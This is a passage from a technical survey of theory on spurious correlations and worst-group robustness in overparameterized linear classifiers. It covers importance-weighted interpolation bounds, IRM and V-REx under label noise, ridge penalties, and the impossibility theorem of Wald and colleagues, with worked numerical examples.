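With 25% of labels flipped, ordinary training fitted 74.5% of the wrong labels, V-REx 41.2% and IRM 26.8%. The IRM accuracy has a standard error of 9.1 points. Qiao and Low also tuned every method on a small validation set from the test distribution, which is often unavailable.

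The advantage did not carry over to real images. With 10% of labels flipped, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 61.4% for ordinary training and 58.8% for IRM. On CelebA it was 63.1% for ordinary training and 60.2% for V-REx. Qiao and Low suggest that pretrained networks need fewer training steps and so memorise less, and that the spurious features may not be much easier to learn than the core ones. In versions of these datasets with two training environments, the strength of the spurious correlation also differed by less than 2 percentage points between environments, compared with 10 points for the digits. IRM and V-REx therefore have a clear advantage only when many labels are wrong, the spurious feature is easy to learn, the environments differ enough, and training lasts long enough for the network to memorise examples.

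### Regularisation and early stopping

The bound of Sanyal and colleagues covers any classifier that meets its conditions, however it was trained. It does not apply if a penalty is strong enough to remove all irrelevant weights, because the shift then cannot affect the classifier's predictions. In their simulations, a stronger L1 penalty raised accuracy both before and after the shift. With flipped labels, however, larger datasets still gave lower accuracy after the shift at every penalty strength. Early stopping worked better on the satellite images, where it was one of the ways to keep the relationship between accuracy before and after the shift positive.

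Qiao and Low's comparison assumes a perfect fit, so it does not apply when training stops before the classifier memorises the wrong labels. A strong enough L2 penalty can prevent memorisation, but it also penalises the core features if they need larger weights than the spurious one. On the digits, group DRO fitted fewer wrong labels than ordinary training after 5,000 steps, but it memorised them when Qiao and Low extended training to 20,000 steps. IRM and V-REx still largely avoided memorising them.

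## The exact error rate of weighted interpolating classifiers

The proofs in the last three sections mostly compare the lengths of weight vectors. This shows which features a classifier relies on, but rarely how many examples it needs. *Sharp analysis of out-of-distribution error for "importance-weighted" estimators in the overparameterized regime* (Lai and Muthukumar, 2024) proves upper and lower bounds on error that differ only in constants, so the sample size they imply is correct up to a constant factor. When the core and spurious features are equally strong, the ordinary minimum-norm classifier needs a sample size proportional to 1/π², where π is the minority fraction. Requiring higher scores on minority examples reduces this to about 1/π.

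### A classifier with adjusted labels

The data follow the earlier Gaussian model with σ = 1 and two groups, so an input with d features has mean yμc + aμs, where a is the spurious attribute. The bounds depend on the lengths rc and rs of the core and spurious directions through

R₊ = rc² + rs² and R₋ = rc² − rs².

R₊ is already a squared length, so R₊² grows with the fourth power of the features' strength.

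The training set has n₊ majority and n₋ minority examples, n in total. Each group has an adjustment weight, Δ₊ or Δ₋, between 0 and 1. The classifier is the shortest w that gives every training example a score of exactly 1/Δ on its correct side, using the Δ of its group. In closed form,

w = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹t,

where the rows of X are the inputs and t lists the adjusted labels y/Δ. Setting both weights to 1 gives the ordinary minimum-norm interpolator. Group-size weights, Δ₊ = n₊/n and Δ₋ = n₋/n, require higher scores from the smaller group.

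The theorem assumes that d is at least n, that at least half of the examples belong to the majority group, and that the core feature is at least as strong as the spurious one (R₋ ≥ 0). It also has four conditions, with a large enough constant C and an allowed failure probability δ:

- n ≥ C ln(1/δ)
- rc² ≥ C n ln(n/δ)
- d ≥ C R₊n
- d ≥ C n² ln(n/δ)

Under these conditions, requiring a score of at least 1/Δ instead of exactly 1/Δ gives the same w, because every training example ends up on the margin. The results therefore also apply to the maximum-margin classifier and its cost-sensitive version.

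### Matching bounds and the sample they require

With probability at least 1 − δ, the error on the minority group is at most

exp(−C₁(α₋n₋R₊² + α₊n₊R₋²)/d)

and at least

C₂ exp(−C₃(α₋n₋R₊² + α₊n₊R₋²)/d).

C₁, C₂ and C₃ are positive constants. The shares α₋ and α₊ add up to 1, and

α₋ = (n₋/Δ₋²)/(n₊/Δ₊² + n₋/Δ₋²).

For the majority group, R₊ and R₋ trade places.

If the two features are equally strong, R₋ is zero and the minority exponent is proportional to α₋n₋ · R₊²/d. Here α₋n₋ acts as an effective sample size for the minority group, and α₊n₊ as one for the majority. Without adjustment, α₋ is n₋/n, so the minority's effective size is n₋²/n = π²n. With group-size weights, α₋ is n₊/n, and both groups have effective size n₊n₋/n = π(1 − π)n.

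To reach a small minority error ε, the effective size times R₊²/d must be of order ln(1/ε). Up to constants, this requires

n ≈ d ln(1/ε)/(π²R₊²) without adjustment, and

n ≈ d ln(1/ε)/(π(1 − π)R₊²) with group-size weights.

The factors 1/π² and 1/(π(1 − π)) are 400 and 21 at π = 5%, and 10,000 and 101 at π = 1%. Doubling the strength of both features reduces each requirement by a factor of 16.

Lai and Muthukumar simulate 200 examples, 10 of them in the minority group. The table gives the effective sizes for that split. It also includes an intermediate adjustment, where the ratio of target scores is the square root of the ratio of group sizes.

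| Adjustment | Target score, minority relative to majority | Effective minority size | Effective majority size |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.5 | 180.5 |
| Square root | 4.4 | 5 | 95 |
| Group size | 19 | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Limit of extreme adjustment | unlimited | 10 | 0 |

Group-size weights multiply the minority's effective size by 19. No other weights give the worse-off group a larger effective size, because the two groups' shares, α₊ and α₋, add up to 1.

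Without adjustment, adding majority examples increases the minority error. With 10 examples in each group, the effective minority size is 5, and adding 180 majority examples lowers it to 0.5. Subsampling the majority group back to 10 examples therefore recovers about half of what group-size weights achieve.

Lai and Muthukumar summarise the condition for vanishing minority error as R₊² being at least of order dn/n₋² without adjustment, and d/n₋ with group-size weights. The second expression omits the factor n₊/n, which lies between one half and 1, so it gives an effective size of 10 instead of 9.5. Both expressions depend on the minority fraction π through n₋, and substituting n₋ = πn recovers the two requirements above.

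### Why the minority fraction enters squared

As before, the noise vectors of different examples are nearly orthogonal when there are many features, and here each has a squared length of about d. The matrix XXᵀ, which contains the dot products of all pairs of inputs, is therefore close to d times the identity matrix. The condition d ≥ C R₊n keeps the features themselves from changing this matrix much. As a result, the classifier is close to a weighted sum of the training inputs, each multiplied by its label and divided by its Δ.

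Without adjustment, that sum points along the average of y·x, which is

μc + (1 − 2π)μs + noise of squared length d/n.

Under these weights, a new minority example has an average score of rc² − (1 − 2π)rs². When the features are equally strong, the spurious feature cancels almost all of the core feature's contribution, leaving πR₊. The weight vector's length is about √(d/n), so the minority error is about Q(πR₊√(n/d)). The square of Q's argument determines how fast the error falls, so that rate depends on π².

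Group-size weights give the majority and minority averages equal influence, so the spurious direction cancels and the average score is R₊/2 in both groups. The noise now has squared length (d/4)(1/n₊ + 1/n₋), which is larger than before because it depends heavily on a few minority examples. The error is about Q(R₊√(n₊n₋/(nd))). *An Analytical Model for Overparameterized Learning Under Class Imbalance* (2025) has the same sum of reciprocals in its error formula for two classes of unequal size without a spurious feature.

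The full proof has to control the inverse of XXᵀ. Lai and Muthukumar start with the matrix for noise alone, then add the spurious direction, then the core direction. They update the inverse after each addition with the Woodbury identity, which gives the exact inverse of a matrix after a low-rank change. They show that the quantities in the error formula change only by constant factors, and that random fluctuations in the noise matrix are small enough to ignore.

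They write out this calculation for the majority group and describe the minority case as identical, but without adjustment the minority case is more delicate. There, the core and spurious contributions nearly cancel, so an error of 10% in each could exceed a remainder of 5%. The steps as written therefore need constants that depend on π, which matters because the claim is about how the error depends on π. But if the noise vectors are exactly orthogonal and the features equally strong, the equations for the two groups separate, and solving them directly confirms the 1/π² rate.

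The simulations also agree. With d = 100,000 and no adjustment, minority error stayed above 10% until R₊² reached about dn/n₋², where the approximate formula gives 16%. With group-size weights, both groups' errors fell at similar rates. In a further simulation with R₊ = 250, the worst-group error fell as Lai and Muthukumar lowered Δ₋ to n₋/n, and below that value the majority had the higher error. That setting violates two of the theorem's conditions even if C = 1, so the pattern extends beyond the theorem's range.

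The 1/π² requirement depends on the features being about equally strong. Suppose the core feature accounts for 60% of R₊. At π = 5%, a new minority example has an average score of 0.24R₊ instead of 0.05R₊, and the effective size for 200 examples is 11.5 instead of 0.5. The average score stays above 0.2R₊ however small π becomes, so the required sample stays bounded as the minority shrinks. If the core feature accounts for only 40%, the average score is negative. The unadjusted classifier then misclassifies more than half of the minority group, and more data does not help while the approximation holds. The theorem assumes R₋ ≥ 0, which excludes this case. Group-size weights still work there because they cancel the spurious direction whatever its strength.

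### The sample sizes for which the formula holds

The conditions also limit n from above, so solving the bounds for n makes sense only if the answer falls within the allowed range. With equal strengths, rc² is R₊/2, and the conditions require

C ln(1/δ) ≤ n ≤ d/(C R₊), with n ln(n/δ) ≤ R₊/(2C).

Together, the two upper limits also guarantee the condition d ≥ C n² ln(n/δ) if C is at least 1.

When d is 900 million, R₊ = 30,000 and π = 5%, the approximate formula gives a minority error of 5% at about 1,080 examples without adjustment and 57 with group-size weights. If C = 1 and δ = 0.05, the theorem's conditions allow between 3 and about 1,460 examples, so both sample sizes qualify. However, the theorem does not specify C, and one lemma in its proof uses a value above 144. With C = 144, no sample size meets the conditions in this example. The theorem therefore establishes how the required number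 of examples scales, but not a particular number.

The core feature in this example is also strong. Its length rc is 122 times the noise in any one direction, so a classifier that used only the core direction would make almost no errors. The only difficulty is finding that direction among 900 million.

The condition on rc² is stronger than it needs to be. Lai and Muthukumar's own lemma shows that, at a fixed minority fraction, it is enough for the core signal to exceed a constant that depends on that fraction. With C = 1 as before, the limit in the example then rises to about 8,600 examples.

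Beyond n = d/R₊, the unadjusted classifier can do better than the 1/π² formula predicts. The solution for exactly orthogonal noise still applies as long as n is much smaller than d. For d = 10 million, R₊ = 1,000 and π = 1%, the 1/π² formula gives about 271,000 examples for a 5% minority error, far above d/R₊ = 10,000. The orthogonal solution gives only about 52,000. In this range, the classifier fits the majority group mostly through the features its examples share, which leaves less noise in the weights. The number of examples needed then grows roughly like 1/π instead of 1/π². With still more data, the error approaches Q(rc), the error of a classifier that uses only the core feature.

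### The trade-off with average accuracy

Lai and Muthukumar conclude that a larger adjustment makes the classifier more robust but less accurate on average. Moving from no adjustment to group-size weights raises the minority's effective size from 0.5 to 9.5 but lowers the majority's from 180.5 to 9.5. This reduces average accuracy because the majority group contains 95% of the examples.

The approximate formula gives the following errors for 200 examples, 10 of them in the minority group. The average error is for new data with the same mix of groups as the training set.

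| R₊²/d | No adjustment: minority / average | Square root: minority / average | Group size: minority / average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 44% / 2.3% | 31% / 2.9% | 25% / 25% |
| 0.2 | 38% / 1.9% | 16% / 0.8% | 8.4% / 8.4% |
| 1 | 24% / 1.2% | 1.3% / 0.06% | 0.1% / 0.1% |

When the signal is weak, group-size weights lower the minority error from 44% to 25% but raise the average error from 2.3% to 25%. When the signal is strong, they lower both errors, because the majority error is negligible with or without the weights and the minority group accounts for most of the average error. The conflict with average accuracy therefore comes from small samples and weak signals rather than from the weighting itself.

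The square-root adjustment has the lowest average error in two of the three rows. It gives the minority group about half the effective size that group-size weights would, while the majority group keeps ten times as much. Someone who cares about both errors may prefer it even though it isn't optimal for the worst group.

Lai and Muthukumar leave open whether any method could avoid the trade-off. Their bounds apply to classifiers that minimise the Euclidean length of w, and a different method, for example one that favours sparse weights, might do better.

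### Target scores and loss weights

Reweighting the logistic loss has no effect in the limit, because it only shifts the scores by a fixed amount. Group-size adjustment fixes the ratio between the two groups' scores, which stays the same however large the scores become. Reweighting a squared loss also has no effect if every example has exactly its target score, because the loss is then zero under any weights, but changing the target does change the solution.

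Weights on the loss can also work if the loss falls like 1/t at high scores t, instead of exponentially. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* shows that gradient descent then converges to a direction that minimises the weighted sum of 1/t over the training examples, so the weights still affect the classifier in the limit.

If majority examples outnumber minority ones by k to 1, the guarantee requires a surprisingly large weight of about k³ on each minority example, although a weight of k would make the groups count equally. Near-orthogonality makes the squared length of w roughly proportional to the sum of the squared scores. Minimising the weighted sum of 1/t at a fixed length then gives each example a score proportional to the cube root of its weight. A weight of k³ therefore makes minority scores k times as large as majority scores, the same ratio as the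 group-size weights. For the 190 and 10 examples above, the weight would be 6,859.

For a loss that falls like 1/tᵃ, the same calculation gives scores proportional to the weight raised to the power 1/(a + 2). As a grows, this exponent approaches zero and the weights lose their influence, with the exponential tail of the logistic loss as the extreme case.

The paper studies class imbalance, with one common class, one rare class and orthogonal class centres. Equally strong features give nearly the same problem, because μc + μs and μc − μs are then orthogonal too, so the results match. With weights of about k³, the exponent in the upper bound grows like n/k, or about πn when π is small. For the maximum-margin classifier, the exponent grows only like n/k², and the classifier's average error on balanced test data is at least 1/8 once the imbalance is severe enough.

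Lai and Muthukumar add a matching lower bound for the weighted classifier and allow any choice of weights. The earlier theorem requires d to be at least of order n³ ln n and the squared signal to be of order n² ln n. They reduce these requirements to n² ln n and n ln n, respectively. They also sharpen another earlier bound, whose exponent was of order R₊²/d and so did not improve with the number of minority examples.

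In experiments from 2021, the loss with a 1/t tail also helped neural networks trained to fit their data perfectly. One task was to tell cats from dogs, with ten times as many cats as dogs. The other used 2% of CelebA, which left 33 images in the smallest group. With reweighting, networks trained with this loss had test accuracy up to 9 percentage points higher than networks trained with cross-entropy, the usual logistic-type loss. Raising the weights to a power above 1 further improved accuracy with the 1/t-tailed loss, as the theory predicts, but made little difference with cross-entropy.

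### What a ridge penalty changes

With a ridge (L2) penalty, the classifier no longer fits every target exactly. Lai and Muthukumar prove that changing the penalty strength λ changes only the constants in their bounds. In the closed form, the penalty replaces XXᵀ with XXᵀ + λI. Since XXᵀ is close to d times the identity, this mostly rescales w, and rescaling doesn't change any prediction. In simulations, a larger penalty lowered worst-group error but changed the exponent only by a constant factor.

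Giving up a perfect fit matters much more in the flipped-label model of Buna and colleagues. There, a classifier that uses only the signal directions can give a constant fraction of the training examples large negative scores. An interpolating classifier can correct these only by placing weight on nuisance directions, which raises its error.

The penalty also matters in ordinary regression with enough data. In *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, Bombari and Mondelli (2025) study a numerical label that depends linearly on core features plus noise. The spurious features are correlated with the core features but have no effect of their own on the label. To measure how much a model relies on the spurious features, they replace an input's core features with those of an unrelated example and compute the covariance between the model's output and the original label. Any remaining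 covariance must come from the spurious features.

Without a penalty, and with more examples than features, this covariance is zero on average over the label noise. Least squares then gives the spurious features zero weight on average, because they add no information about the label once the core features are in the model. With a penalty, the spurious features can get weight, because splitting weight between two correlated features makes the weight vector shorter.

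Their formula becomes simple when the features come in pairs, one core and one spurious, each with variance 1 and correlation ρ within the pair. If τ is the effective penalty, which is close to λ when examples greatly outnumber features, the covariance is

ρ²τ/((1 + τ)² − ρ²),

and the spurious weight divided by the core weight is ρτ/(1 + τ − ρ²). For two features equal to ±1, a minority fraction of 5% corresponds to ρ = 1 − 2π = 0.9.

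| Effective penalty τ | Covariance due to the spurious feature | Spurious weight divided by core weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.31 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.76 |
| 10 | 0.07 | 0.88 |

The covariance peaks at 0.28, near τ = 0.44, and then falls because a heavy penalty shrinks all of the model's outputs. That decline would not help a classifier, because its predictions depend only on the direction of w, and the ratio of the weights keeps rising towards ρ.

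This limit explains why the penalty has so little effect in Lai and Muthukumar's setting. Their unadjusted classifier combines μc and μs in the ratio 1 to 1 − 2π, which is also the limit under a very heavy penalty. With far more features than examples, the noise acts as a penalty of size d. This already exceeds the signal's contribution of about R₊n, so adding λ cannot change the ratio much.

Tuning the penalty for accuracy on the training distribution still leaves some reliance on the spurious features. Bombari and Mondelli prove that, with enough examples per feature and uncorrelated core features of equal variance, the penalty that minimizes test loss lies in the range where the covariance is positive and increases with the penalty. A little reliance on the spurious features lowers the error as long as the correlation holds.

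Nonlinear models can have such a penalty even when λ = 0. Bombari and Mondelli analyse random-features regression, which passes the inputs through a fixed random layer and trains only the output weights. When the layer has many more units than there are examples, the model's predictions approach those of linear regression with a positive penalty. The size of this penalty depends on how nonlinear the activation function is. In a simulation with 800 input features and 2,000 examples, the tanh function gave an effective λ of about 0.05 and clear reliance on the spurious features, while a nearly linear function gave about 0.005 and almost no reliance.

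### When no ridge penalty is good enough

A ridge penalty can also limit how fast the error falls with n. *Benign Overfitting in Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Linear Models* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) studies regression in which the inputs vary strongly along a few major directions and weakly along many minor ones. The distribution of the inputs changes between training and test, but their relation to the label stays fixed. If the test inputs vary no more along the minor directions than the training inputs do, the error of ridge regression can fall at the same rate as it would without a shift.

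The result is different when the minor directions matter more at test time. In one construction, the major directions have variance 1 in training and about √n minor directions have variance of order 1/√n, but at test time every direction has variance 1. Tang and colleagues prove that the excess squared error of ridge regression is then at least of order 1/√n for every positive penalty.

The rate comes from two competing errors. When the penalty λ is above √n, fitting label noise along the minor directions adds an error of order n/λ². The penalty also shrinks the weights on the major directions, which adds an error of order λ²/n². The best choice is λ = n^(3/4), where both errors are of order 1/√n. With 10,000 examples, the excess error is 0.01, ignoring constants.

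If the label depends only on the major directions, principal component regression can reach a rate of 1/n in the same construction, or 0.0001 for 10,000 examples. It estimates those directions from half of the data, fits an unpenalised regression on them using the other half, and gives every other direction zero weight. The method needs a clear gap in variance between the major and minor directions, and it would discard a core feature that varied little in training.

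A spurious feature among the major directions would remain in the regression, and the minority fraction π then limits the accuracy. In Tang and colleagues' analysis, the leading error term is (v²/n) tr(Σtrain⁻¹Σtest), where v² is the noise variance, n is the number of training examples, and Σtrain and Σtest are the covariances of the major features in training and at test time. For one core and one spurious feature, both equal to ±1, the trace is 1/π if all test examples come from the minority group. The error is then of order v²/(πn), the noise variance divided by the number of minority examples. With only a few features to fit, unpenalised regression without any adjustment for group size therefore needs a sample proportional to 1/π. By the two-world argument, every algorithm needs a sample that scales this way when π is small.

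## Why every classifier that separates the training data can fail

The theorems on minimum-norm and maximum-margin classifiers each cover only one way of fitting the training data. A learner could separate the training examples differently, for instance by adding a penalty for unequal performance across environments. Wald and colleagues prove that changing the training method may not help. Their theorem covers every learned classifier that separates the data with a prescribed margin, however it was trained.

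### Two environments and a prescribed margin

The data follow the earlier Gaussian model with d features. Of the N = N1 + N2 training examples, N1 come from an environment with θ1 = 1, and N2 come from a second environment with a different value, θ2. The learner knows which environment each example came from.

The normalised margin is the margin divided by σ√d, the typical length of an example's noise. At a normalised margin of 0.01, the example closest to the boundary is on the correct side, at a distance of 1% of that length.

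The theorem starts from two sample sizes above 65, a target error ε, a normalised margin γ of at most 1/(4√N), and a θ2 above −N1γ/√(288N2). For any such choice there are feature strengths rc and rs, a noise level σ and a number of features d > N for which each of these statements holds with probability at least 99%:

- An algorithm learns a classifier with robust error below ε from the training data.
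- The average of y·x over all the training examples separates them with a normalised margin above 1/(4√N).
- If the core and spurious directions are uniformly random, any learned classifier that separates the data with normalised margin γ has a robust error of at least ½.

The first statement holds only if θ2 differs from 1, because at θ2 = 1 the two environments are identical. "Learned" means that the classifier depends on the training data and not on μc or μs directly. Without that restriction the third statement would be false.

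Suppose there are 800 training examples at θ = 1 and 100 at θ = 0, with 100 million features, rc = 57σ and rs = 2rc. The largest γ the theorem allows is then 1/120. Someone who knew μc could build a classifier with most of its weight along μc and a small weight along each training example's noise vector. To reach a normalised margin of 1/120, the noise part needs to make up only a sixteenth of the squared length of w. The robust error is then about Q(0.97rc/σ) = Q(55), which is effectively zero.

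So a robust classifier that separates the training data exists. The learner can't construct it because each training input is a sum of core signal, spurious signal and noise, and 900 inputs are too few to estimate these parts precisely enough.

### Random directions

The proof can cover every way of computing w from the data because μc and μs are drawn at random. Any w is a weighted sum of the training inputs plus a remainder orthogonal to all of them. Given the data, the parts of μc and μs orthogonal to the inputs are equally likely to point in any direction in that orthogonal space. The remainder can therefore do no better than a random guess at their directions, and a remainder of length 1 typically has a dot product with μc of only about rc/√d.

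In the example, that is 0.0001rc. Averaging y·x over the 100 examples of the second environment and scaling the result to length 1 gives about 0.057rc, 570 times as much. Weight outside the span of the training inputs does not help the learner, so the proof can be limited to weighted sums of them.

*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) had already used a random mean direction to prove a lower bound for every learning algorithm. In its model, the two classes are normal distributions centred at m and −m, the entries of m are independent standard normal values, and an adversary may change each feature of a test input by up to a fixed amount. Given the training data, m is still normally distributed, with a known mean z. To the learner, a new positive example is therefore centred at z and a new negative one at −z. If no entry of z exceeds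 the adversary's limit in absolute value, the adversary can subtract z from positive examples and add it to negative ones. Both classes then have the same distribution, so any classifier has an expected error of at least one half.

With 100 million features, σ² = 4,000 and shifts of at most 0.5 per feature, one training example is enough to get an ordinary error of about 0.6%. But the expected robust error is still at least 49% with 25 examples, according to the formula of Schmidt and colleagues. The adversary in this proof applies one fixed shift per class regardless of the classifier, whereas Sanyal and colleagues computed their shifts from each trained model.

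Schmidt and colleagues' bound applies to all algorithms because the data contain too little information about m. In the problems Wald and colleagues study, the data contain enough information to learn a robust classifier, but the learner fails because it is required to separate the training set.

### How much weight the first environment must receive

To see the effect of that requirement, measure all lengths in units of σ√d and scale w to length 1. Let B1 be the total weight that w gives to the vectors y·x from the first environment, and B2 the total for the second. Noise vectors are nearly orthogonal to each other and to both signals, so

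w·μc ≈ rc²(B1 + B2)

w·μs ≈ rs²(B1 + θ2B2).

The robust error is at least one half whenever the second quantity is at least as large as the first.

In the hard problems both features are very short compared with the noise. The score of a training example is then roughly its own weight in the sum, and separating the data with normalised margin γ forces every weight to be at least about γ. That makes B1 at least N1γ. Because the squared weights add up to at most 1, B2 is at most √N2. Every separating classifier therefore fails if

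rs²/rc² ≥ (N1γ + √N2)/(N1γ + θ2√N2),

provided that the denominator is positive.

With θ2 = 0, the second environment contains no spurious correlation, so a learner should ideally rely on it as much as possible. The margin requirement prevents this by forcing some weight onto each of the 800 examples from the first environment. In the example, B1 is at least 6.7 and B2 is at most 10, so a spurious feature 1.6 times as strong as the core feature is enough to cause failure.

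This simplified calculation ignores that the noise vectors overlap slightly and that the features contribute to the training scores. These effects let an example reach the margin with a weight slightly below γ. Wald and colleagues account for both by expressing the smallest possible weight on the first environment as a convex optimisation problem and passing to its dual.

The dual problem has one non-negative multiplier for the margin requirement of each training example. Any choice of multipliers gives a valid lower bound on the minimum, so the proof needs only one good choice, not the exact solution. Giving every example in the first environment the same multiplier, and all others zero, amounts to adding up N1 inequalities. In the example, this lowers the guaranteed B1 from 6.7 to about 5.5. At that minimum, the spurious contribution is at least 22rc² and the core contribution is at most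 15.5rc². A larger B1 widens the gap, so every learned classifier that separates these 900 examples with a normalised margin of 1/120 has a robust error of at least one half.

### What the constants allow

The theorem's limit on θ2 is restrictive at ordinary sample sizes. With 800 examples in the first environment, 100 in the second, and γ = 1/120, the theorem covers only θ2 above about −0.04, which excludes even a mildly reversed spurious correlation. Covering every θ2 down to −1 requires N1γ ≥ √(288N2). With 66 examples in the second environment, the fewest the theorem permits, the first environment needs about 304,000 examples.

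Much of this comes from the factor 288. The simplified calculation replaces the theorem's √(288N2) with √N2, which moves the limit for 800 and 100 examples from −0.04 to −0.67 and reduces the 304,000 examples to about 1,100.

But a sharper proof could not remove the limit altogether. Suppose θ2 = −1, so that the two environments are a majority and a minority group. The group-size weights of Lai and Muthukumar then give both groups the same total weight, and the spurious direction cancels. With 800 and 100 examples, the resulting classifier separates the data without relying on the spurious feature, and its normalised margin is about 0.012, above 1/120. The theorem of Wald and colleagues covers θ2 = −1 only when the first environment is so much larger than the second that the group-size classifier no longer attains the required margin. The theorem is therefore compatible with Lai and Muthukumar's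 proof that such a classifier can have vanishing worst-group error.

The prescribed margin also determines how strong the spurious feature must be for separation to guarantee failure. The table gives the smallest such rs/rc for 800 and 100 examples, calculated with the simplified formula.

| Normalised margin γ | θ2 = 0.5 | θ2 = 0 | θ2 = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/120 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 3.2 |
| 1/1,200 | 1.4 | 4.0 | no guarantee |
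| 1/12,000 | 1.4 | 12 | no guarantee |

The result is strongest when the spurious feature agrees with the label in both environments, because the feature then contributes in the same direction in every training example and no combination with positive weights can cancel it. At θ2 = 0.5, the required ratio is at most √2, however small the margin.

### An algorithm that does not need to separate the data

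The algorithm behind the first statement of the theorem has two stages. It begins by splitting each environment's examples in half.

1. On the first halves, it averages y·x separately in each environment, which gives two vectors, w1 and w2.
2. On the second halves, it looks for the best classifier of the form v1w1 + v2w2 that also satisfies an invariance condition. One such condition is that examples with a positive label have the same average score in both environments.

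The average of y(w·x) in an environment is w·μc + θ w·μs. If two environments with different θ have the same average, w·μs must be zero. The second stage adjusts only two numbers, so a modest number of fresh examples is enough to enforce this condition reliably.

Let n be the size of the smaller environment. Apart from constants and the allowed failure probability, Wald and colleagues require the spurious strength rs² to be at least of order σ²√d/n. Otherwise the held-out examples can't show whether a combination still contains the spurious feature. The core strength rc² has to exceed the same level, as well as σ²rs²/(n rc²) and

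Q⁻¹(ε) σ²√(d/n),

where Q⁻¹(ε) is the value at which Q equals ε. They also assume that θ1 and θ2 differ by more than 0.1, and the general version of the result depends on the size of that gap. The last condition usually decides the sample size. Solving it for n gives

n of order (Q⁻¹(ε))² d σ⁴/rc⁴,

so a core feature twice as strong needs a sixteenth of the examples, just as in Lai and Muthukumar's bounds. Adding data to the larger environment doesn't help.

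In the example with θ2 = 0, the ideal combination is w2 alone, which has an error of about 1.1% at every θ. If the estimated invariance condition is off by one standard deviation in the harmful direction, the robust error rises to about 1.6%.

The third statement of the theorem does not apply to the algorithm because the algorithm can give training examples zero or negative weight. For example, when θ2 = 0.5, the spurious direction cancels in w2 − 0.5w1, and every first-environment example used to compute w1 enters the classifier with the wrong sign. With the strengths above, the classifier gets all 400 of those training examples wrong, so a learner that selected models by training error would discard it. Yet it errs on only about 13% of new examples from any environment.

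Fresh data for the second stage is not enough by itself. Last-layer retraining, a popular method for neural networks, also has two stages. It trains a network in the ordinary way and then refits only the final linear layer on held-out examples. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) reports no improvement over ordinary training when the held-out set has the same balance of groups as the training set, but retraining helps when the held-out set is more balanced. Instead of a more balanced set, the two-stage algorithm uses the invariance condition, which requires environment labels.

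### Simulations and Waterbirds

Wald and colleagues tested the theory in 2022 on simulated data with 800 examples at θ = 1, 100 at θ = 0 and rs = 2rc. They increased the number of features d and reduced the noise level so that (rc/σ)² grew like √(d/N), the rate at which the core feature stays learnable. They compared ordinary logistic regression with methods meant to make classifiers robust across environments, including IRM, V-REx and group DRO.

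With few features, no method could fit the training set perfectly, and the methods designed for robustness had clearly lower robust error than ordinary training. As the number of features d grew, they all reached perfect training accuracy and lost this advantage. IRM became almost indistinguishable from ordinary training. The two-stage algorithm, with a V-REx penalty in its second stage, did not fit the training set perfectly and remained robust at large d.

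This pattern matches the theorem's prediction, but the simulation can't rule out a simpler explanation. All of these methods use gradient-based training, and once the training loss is close to zero in every environment, a penalty on differences between environments has almost no effect. The theorem also implies that even a better penalty would not have prevented failure if the classifier still separated the data with a sufficient margin.

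The second test treated Waterbirds as a fairness problem, with the background as the protected attribute. The goal was equal opportunity, meaning the same false negative rate on land and water backgrounds. Wald and colleagues passed features from a pretrained network through random projections of different sizes and trained linear classifiers on the projected features, much as Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues had done. The baseline added a penalty for unequal scores to the usual loss. In the two-stage version, they trained one classifier per background, then combined the two using the same penalty.

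The penalty narrowed the gap in false negative rates for small baseline models but had little effect on those that fitted every training image. This may be because those models have no false negatives on the training images for either background, so there is no training gap to reduce. In the two-stage version, the penalty reduced the gap by 20% on average, regardless of model size.

A 20% reduction leaves most of the gap. The experiment also compares each method with and without its penalty, so it is evidence that the penalty still works in large models when it is applied in a second stage. It is weaker evidence that the two-stage method is a good way to train a classifier on Waterbirds, where methods such as group DRO with early stopping already had low worst-group error.

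### A problem chosen after the margin

Wald and colleagues subtitled the 2023 conference version of the paper *Interpolation and Invariance Are Fundamentally at Odds*, and wrote in the abstract that the result holds "with an arbitrarily small margin". This is true in the sense that for every margin, however small, there is a problem in which separating the data with that margin guarantees failure. The problem's feature strengths and number of features can depend on the margin, so a smaller margin can require a different problem.

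In a fixed problem, a learner may be able to avoid the failure by accepting a smaller margin. Suppose the earlier example has 800 training points at θ = 1 and 100 at θ = 0, and each point from the second environment gets 200 times the weight of one from the first. The weighted average of y·x still classifies all 900 training points correctly, with a normalised margin of about 0.0006, and it barely uses the spurious feature.

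| Classifier | Normalised margin on the training data | Error at θ = 1 | Error at θ = 0 | Error at θ = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 900 examples | 0.03 | about 0 | about 0 | nearly 100% |
| Second environment weighted 200 to 1 | 0.0006 | below 0.01% | 0.04% | 0.2% |
| Two-stage algorithm, ideal combination | makes training errors | 1.1% | 1.1% | 1.1% |

The first classifier is almost perfect on new data from both training environments and almost always wrong when the spurious correlation reverses. The second interpolates in the sense that it makes no training errors, and it beats the two-stage algorithm because it uses all 100 examples from the second environment instead of half of them. However, it requires knowing, or finding out from held-out data, that the second environment is the one to trust. A classifier with perfect training accuracy can therefore succeed in this problem,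 but the size of its margin matters, and ordinary training tends to push towards a large one.

This is no longer possible at θ2 = 0.5. With the same feature strengths, the weak signals cannot lift the first environment's examples over the boundary unless their weights are positive or only slightly negative, and the classifier relies on the spurious feature at any margin. Whether interpolation itself is harmful thus depends on whether any environment is nearly free of the spurious correlation, which cannot be determined from training accuracy.

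The theorem is also hard to apply to an existing dataset. The proof relies on constants without stated values, so the required number of features is unknown. The theorem also depends on the strengths of the true core and spurious directions, and the learner is still trying to find those directions. The hard problems are also unusual, because the core feature must exceed the noise in any one direction by a factor that grows like the fourth root of d, but be negligible compared with the total noise. In the example, these ratios are 57 and 0.0057.

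The theorem also does not give a required sample size. Its lower bound of one half holds at every N only because the problem may change with N. If the problem stays fixed while the dataset grows, the assumption of weak features eventually fails. In the example, N times the squared spurious strength passes 1 at about 7,700 examples. The classifier still has about 13,000 times as many weights as examples at that point, so the argument stops applying long before the classifier loses the ability to fit all the training data.

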